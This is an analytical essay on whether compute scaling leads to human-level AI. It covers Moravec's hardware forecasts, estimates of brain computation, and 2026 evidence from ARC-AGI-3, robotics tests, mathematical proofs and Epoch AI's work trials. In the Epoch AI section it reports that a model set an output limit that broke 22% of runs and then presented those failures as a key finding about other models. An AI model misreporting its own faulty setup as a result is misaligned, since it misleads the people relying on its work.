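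Cheap hardware took much longer. Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017, reaches about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but it still cost about $10,000 in 2020. If price-performance then grew at the rates measured for AI chips and graphics chips, the same speed would cost $1,000 between 2025 and 2028, or a year or more earlier if one allows for inflation since 1998. Gaming cards may have got there sooner. (In 64-bit arithmetic, even the processors in LineShine fall short of 10¹⁴, but detecting edges in an image doesn't need that accuracy.)

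| Level | Forecast | Reached | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 | No dramatic breakthrough in general AI |
| 10¹⁷, fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | By 2020 | GPT-3 |
| 10¹⁴, one chip for about $10,000 | – | By 2020 | GPT-3 |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | About 2025 | Models that write software and prove theorems |

The hardware forecasts were good. But for years after 2005, the world had a computer as powerful as a human brain, by Moravec's measure, and still had no AI with human-level ability.

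### Fast hardware without the right software

BlueGene/L could have done much more than anyone used it for. At its June 2005 speed, the computation that trained AlexNet would have taken

4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP / 1.37 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 3,600 seconds

or one hour. A neural network might have run at only 1% of that speed, but then it would have taken about four days. So the hardware for AlexNet existed seven years before AlexNet did. Nobody had collected the photographs, and the people who might have tried it didn't have the machine.

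Karpathy's nanochat is stronger evidence of this. Training a model to match GPT-2 took three hours on eight chips, which is at most about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at an H100's peak speed. In November 2005, 14 years before GPT-2, BlueGene/L was fast enough to do that much computation in under four days. Computing power equal to the brain's was therefore not enough to produce even GPT-2, let alone human-level AI. It is doubtful, though, that anyone could have found nanochat's methods with the computers of 2005.

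Comparisons with animals also suggest that hardware isn't sufficient. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than humans but lack human-level language and abstract understanding. He thought a fairly simple difference in the brain might explain this. When the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch objected to Moravec that the right structure was necessary as well as speed, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while early AI computers had fallen short of the human brain's computing power by a factor of a hundred million.

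### What the 2020s show about necessity

Moravec's reply holds up well for the methods that worked. Better ideas alone could not have made Qwen3-8B or GPT-3 practical in 1985. Qwen3-8B needs 16 billion FLOP per token, so a 1-MIPS computer would take almost four and a half hours to produce each token. Training GPT-3 on BlueGene/L would have taken 34 years.

An AI may not need the 10¹⁴ operations a second that Moravec estimated for the brain. At ten tokens a second, Qwen3-8B uses 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about a six-hundredth of that. It can't do everything a person can, but it handles a good deal of language, which many people in 1998 would have considered one of the hardest parts of intelligence. Progress in the 2020s is good evidence that AI needed far more computing power than researchers had in 1990, but poor evidence for any exact threshold.

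Moravec said in 2026 that his forecast was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). But he had been wrong about the method. He had expected people to design separate modules for separate abilities, and had thought Geoffrey Hinton's neural networks were a dead end. Bostrom was wrong about backpropagation. A forecaster who looks only at hardware can apparently get the decade right even when wrong about the software. That is some evidence that hardware matters, but it is one case, and the brain estimate behind the forecast could easily have been wrong.

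### How far estimates of the brain differ

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report to the funder Open Philanthropy. He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

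Carlsmith put most weight on counting signals between neurons. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated his upper bound in the same way, but assumed that each neuron fires 100 times a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's formula would give about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

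| Estimate | Method | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Anders Sandberg, replying to Moravec | Links between groups of neurons | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, upper bound | Signals at synapses | 10¹⁷ |
| Blue Brain project, cited by Bostrom | Detailed simulation of each neuron | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith | Signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Moravec's retina figure, scaled up in several ways | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
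| Carlsmith | Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

The last two rows show how fragile Moravec's method is. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adapts to different lighting, anticipates motion and signals when something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict its output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though these networks may use far more computation than the job requires. Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds a further factor of 1,000 in uncertainty, because the result depends on whether one scales by volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

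These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

Because hardware improves quickly, such errors change the dates less than one might expect. Supercomputers become ten times faster about every four years, and they went from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ between roughly 2000 and 2018. Price-performance has grown more slowly, so cheap hardware takes 23 to 33 years to cover the same range. Moravec's forecast that a $1,000 machine would match the brain in the 2020s therefore depended partly on a lucky choice of 10¹⁴.

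### Running a mind and training one

These figures are for running a mind that has already been trained, and training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

One could estimate a person's training compute in the same way. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would perform 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP by the age of 30. Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above that range. But evolution has shaped the brain, so a child doesn't start from random parameters, and children learn from far less text than language models do. A lifetime's computation is therefore not a reliable guide to how much compute current training methods need.

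Moravec predicted that training would need more computing power than use. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the learning and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. He was right about this arrangement, but his ratio was far too low. A computer running at his brain estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training, and a computer 1,000 times as fast would need 160 years. Finishing in three months would take around 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 600,000 times the brain estimate.

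This also explains why developers didn't wait for the $1,000 computer. Moravec asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to build one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But a company that trains a model once can run copies of it for millions of customers, so it can afford a training computer that costs billions.

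## Whether scaling alone will yield human-level intelligence

By Moravec's estimate, BlueGene/L had as much computing power as a human brain in 2005, but nobody knew how to train even GPT-2 on it. Developers now have methods that turn computation into useful abilities, and people disagree about whether applying more computation to these methods would lead to human-level intelligence. They often mean different things by both "human-level intelligence" and "scaling alone".

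### What counts as human-level

Most people in this debate talk about *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. By this standard, he called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in November 2026, because it was still well behind people in parts of many tasks.

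ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests, defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. François Chollet, who designed the original test, compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. By ARC Prize's definition, a model that had mastered every existing profession could still fall short if it needed a million examples to learn a new one.

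Others ask what human work AI could replace. Epoch AI checks whether it would accept a model's work from one of its own employees. Dario Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a data center", which would be far more capable than one ordinary worker.

Whether an existing model counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. ARC Prize tested the model and declined to call it AGI.

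### Three versions of "scaling alone"

The claim that scaling alone is enough comes in three versions:

- A *bigger model* is enough. Developers keep the same network design and the same objective, predicting the next token, and add parameters, text and compute.
- *Current methods* are enough. Developers also scale up reinforcement learning, long reasoning and the use of tools, and keep refining all of these, but need no fundamentally new idea.
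- *Some general method* is enough. A method that learns and improves with compute will get there, though perhaps nobody has invented it yet.

The claim that scaling some general method will be enough is the easiest version to accept, but the least useful for forecasting, because it leaves open which method and how much compute. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports this version, so Sutton can believe in scaling and still think that developers are scaling the wrong thing. The claim that bigger models will be enough is the boldest version, and no leading developer relies on it any more. Most of the current disagreement is about whether scaling today's methods will be enough.

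### The scaling hypothesis in its defenders' words

The best-known argument that scaling alone could yield human-level intelligence is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the writer Gwern. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and had much the same design. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern called such effects the "blessings of scale", by which he meant that problems that seem to need complicated designs go away when a simple network becomes large enough and learns from enough varied data. The scaling hypothesis extends this to intelligence as a whole, which would need only simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale out of reach in 2020.

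Gwern also suggested why this might happen. A network can lower its loss by memorising examples or by learning the rule behind them, and memorising usually comes first because it is easier. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of these sums in the space that a general procedure for addition takes up, which is enough to cover the sums in a small collection of text. With far more text, the memorised list would have to become enormous, and the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict the next token. Learning new tasks from a few examples might arise in the same way, because the web contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately would be wasteful.

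The claim that scaling alone will yield human-level intelligence was a conjecture, and researchers were still debating it. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start fading by about 100 billion parameters, and he took GPT-3's results as evidence that they had not. But he also called GPT-3's design old and flawed, and expected better ones. His essay therefore gives more support to the idea that current methods, broadly understood, will reach human-level intelligence than to the idea that an ever larger GPT-3 will.

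Amodei's version is older. In 2017, when he was at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that he still believed it. It holds that clever techniques matter very little, and that progress depends on about seven things:

1. The amount of raw compute
2. The quantity of data
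3. The quality of the data, which should also cover a broad range
4. How long the model trains
5. An objective that keeps working at larger scales, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a reasonable range
7. Conditioning, which also helps to keep training numerically stable

Amodei listed the last two of his seven factors together and described them loosely. Only raw compute and training time are compute in the usual sense. Two others concern data, and the remaining three are methods that people had to invent. In Gundlach's experiments on a small Transformer, moving a normalisation step produced the largest single gain. Amodei's hypothesis therefore includes much of what others call better data and algorithmic progress, and it is a claim about current methods.

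In 2019 Amodei thought the odds that scaling would work were about even. He now gives a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within ten years. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel.

### What the argument needs

For current methods to reach human-level intelligence, four things have to be true:

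- Performance keeps improving predictably with scale.
- The improvement includes the abilities that matter.
- Compute, data and money can grow far enough.
- No missing ability needs a fundamentally new idea.

The growth of inputs will probably slow around the end of the decade, as explained earlier, so the argument is safer if the goal is close. How much growth to expect before then also depends on what one counts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year:

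1.5 (hardware) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 11, rounded down to 10

If the trend continued, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years. Hardware and spending alone would increase it 3.75 times a year, or about 53-fold over the same period. The rest must come from new algorithms, so anyone who extrapolates effective compute is assuming a steady supply of new ideas. Genewein and colleagues think the trend could continue until at least the end of the decade, but that the current paradigm could equally well reach its limits by then.

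### Whether the improvement will continue

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was returning to an "age of research" with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and said they generalise far worse than people.

Three months later, Amodei answered that pretraining still brings gains and that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern. He said that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of training time. Published results partly support this, but they cover narrower ranges than those for pretraining.

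Genewein and colleagues point out that if each fixed step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute brings only steady progress. They don't think anyone can say yet whether abilities will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

The models of 2026 don't settle the disagreement between Sutskever and Amodei. GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessors, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space describes the model as "lightly looped", which usually means that the network runs some of its layers more than once. If so, the network's design changed too. Sutskever could count all this as research, while Amodei could see it as scaling with a few refinements.

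### Whether it brings the abilities that matter

Predicting a model's error is much easier than predicting its abilities. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that only the weak hypothesis can be proved wrong, because the strong one doesn't predict which abilities will emerge or when. If an ability fails to emerge, a supporter of the strong hypothesis can always say that it needs a larger model.

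This is a fair criticism of the scaling hypothesis in general, but people can still make testable predictions about particular abilities. Chollet, a sceptic, did so with the ARC-AGI tests, which he designed around puzzles that people find easy and that a model can't solve by recalling its training text. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In 2025 GPT-4.5, which had a very large pretraining run, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the reasoning model o3 scored only 1 to 2%.

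ARC Prize introduced a third test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), made up of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 games and a study of 458 participants, and says "We do not yet have AGI."

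The scores then rose very quickly. The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the others from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
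| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

At the usual rate, training compute would have grown only about 1.7-fold between May and September, so a larger training run is unlikely to explain the whole jump. Part of the jump comes from how the test works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. A modest improvement in working out the rules can therefore turn many failures into successes at once. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, since anyone can play the public ones.

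Chollet's criticism of pretraining has held up reasonably well, because the models that pass his tests also learned through reinforcement learning. His tests are therefore evidence against the claim that bigger models alone will reach human-level intelligence, though they now also support current methods, which passed all three. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because its games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the real world often has neither. The foundation is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

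### Whether people learn from far less data

Some critics accept that models will keep improving but think they lack something basic to human learning. The most obvious gap is the amount of data. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

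Patel put to Amodei the related objection that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. He was paraphrasing what he took Sutton to mean in a 2025 interview, in which Sutton criticised language models for learning to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

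Amodei agreed that the difference in data between models and people is a real puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. Since evolution has already shaped the human brain, he placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's learning. He said that models are very good at using new information in their input, which he compared to something between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

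The comparison with evolution helps only partly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain nearly as much knowledge as trillions of words. But it could contain a very good way of learning, which critics say language models lack.

Patel also asked why developers build so many practice environments if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is to get models to generalise, as happened in pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise too as developers move from mathematics competitions to many kinds of tasks.

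Results on ARC-AGI-3, which counts the actions a player needs, give this reply some support. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In one setup, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. A model that needed an enormous amount of data for its original training can thus learn some new tasks from less experience than most people need.

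### Whether models can keep learning

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use information in its input, but it loses that information when the conversation ends unless someone saves notes for the next one. This puts it at a disadvantage to human employees, who become able to take on more responsibility partly by remembering past projects.

Amodei replies that a model can learn a lot within a long input, and that only the cost of inference prevents inputs from getting longer. An input of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 25 days of language at 30,000 words a day. That is plenty for one project, but far less than the experience someone gains from several years in a job.

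Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on memory. ARC Prize ran the model in two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a task. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other. With no extra reasoning effort, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Preserving earlier work improved the score more than raising the reasoning effort did, and required changing only the software around the model.

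Epoch AI uses the board game Earthborne Rangers to test learning over a longer period. Each model plays eight practice games and then two that count. The original analysis was titled *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average scored above the median person and have occasionally matched the best people. A high score alone doesn't show that practice helped, because a model could have played well from the beginning.

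Better memory may be enough for many jobs, in which case current methods need no new idea here. It is much less clear that notes and long inputs can replace years of learning that changes a model's parameters.

### Whether text can teach a model about the world

Yann LeCun, who developed LeNet-5, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and acting. He wants AI systems to have *world models*, which predict what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. In his approach, a network predicts an abstract description of the next state and omits unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

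Astra seems to build something like a world model when it plays ARC-AGI-3. It wrote compact notes, in a notation it invented as it played, on where objects were, how they interacted and the order in which actions had to come. But those games are small and follow fixed rules, and controlling a body is much messier.

In a November 2026 test, nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It could play a toy piano, and all nine models could steer around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they put away five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials.

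This looks like good evidence for LeCun, but some of the trouble may come from the controls. In an experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 out of 10 attempts. After researchers let it adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots on another simulated test, and that it improved even on robot tasks it had never been trained for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic as saying that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". Current models are still furthest behind people in physical skill. It is unclear whether they lack a new idea, better hands or just more practice.

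### Whether neural networks need symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks can't reason reliably alone, and that AI needs to combine them with explicit symbols and rules, as in algebra or computer code. Much of the best recent work does use symbols. Astra wrote its own tools for each game in a separate setup that let it run code during ARC-AGI-3. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and to check its predictions against what happened.

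Marcus's supporters can fairly say that he asked for this combination. Defenders of scaling can answer that the network learned to write code through training on text and reinforcement learning, without anyone building symbols into it. The evidence so far suggests that symbols are very useful, but that researchers don't have to design a new kind of network to get them. This favors current methods, which include tools, over the strict view that it is enough to build bigger networks that only predict text.

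### What AI researchers expected in 2025

People often cite a survey in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that experts reject scaling. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, and 53% were from North America, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also lists abilities that the panel found missing, including long-term planning, continuous learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and a deeper understanding of physical reality.

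The question was about current approaches in general, so it is closest to the current-methods version of the claim. It was unclear how much refinement would still count as scaling up, so some respondents may have considered only larger pretraining runs, while others may have included reinforcement learning.

The press also overstated the result. Landymore's headline, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, goes well beyond the question researchers were asked. Someone can doubt that current approaches will reach AGI and still expect them to be enormously useful, or to be part of a system that does reach it.

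The survey is good evidence that scepticism was common among academic researchers in early 2025, but weaker evidence about what will happen. Company researchers, who see unreleased models but also have more reason to be optimistic, made up less than a fifth of the sample. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time, and the best of them could solve hardly any ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Many respondents might answer differently after the results of 2026.

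### Proofs of long-open problems

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Genewein and colleagues list other successes, such as an OpenAI proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. They also list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath.

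These results make it very hard to argue that language models only repeat or recombine their training text, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. If originality was supposed to be the missing ability, current methods seem to have it, at least in mathematics.

Mathematics is also the best case for current methods, because a computer can check a proof and reward a model for it. A model may fail thousands of times before it finds a proof, but the proof is still valid. In many other kinds of work, nobody can easily tell which of a thousand attempts was the good one. Amodei says that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to others, but this is also where he has the most doubt.

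The proofs are little evidence for or against the claim that bigger models alone will be enough, because developers also trained these models with reinforcement learning and let them reason at length. The proofs fit well with the claim that general methods will be enough, but so would almost any success by a learning system.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In February 2026, Anson Ho tried models on tasks from his job, and they failed all of them. He expected this to change by the end of the decade. In October, Epoch AI ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It judged the results by the standard it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand over the task.

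In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, although it had plenty of examples to learn from. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement.

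Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

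The test is small and comes from one organisation. It is harder to pass than it sounds, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step. If a test keeps only unsolved tasks, models will fail every task on it until they can do nearly everything.

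Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. The best result rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Despite this sixfold increase, AI still falls short of the professional standard on about five projects in six. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained.

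In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate what AI can do in practice. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. However, staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

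These results show that current methods had not reached the employer's standard at the scale of late 2026. They can't show that the methods never will, because a model that fails today may pass after more training. Fable's average rose by 17 points from one version to the next, if the two rounds are comparable, while Astra's didn't change. On the bigger-model version of the claim, the test is no more informative than the proofs, because it didn't compare models that differed only in size. It is barely relevant to the general-method version, which allows for methods that nobody has tried.

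The mistakes in Epoch AI's test are mostly errors of judgement, such as treating a faulty setup as a discovery. They are hard to correct with reinforcement learning because even a careful person might need hours to spot them. If skills from mathematics and programming carry over to tasks that require judgement, current methods may only need more scale. If they don't, developers will need a better way to reward good judgement, and it is debatable whether that would still count as scaling.
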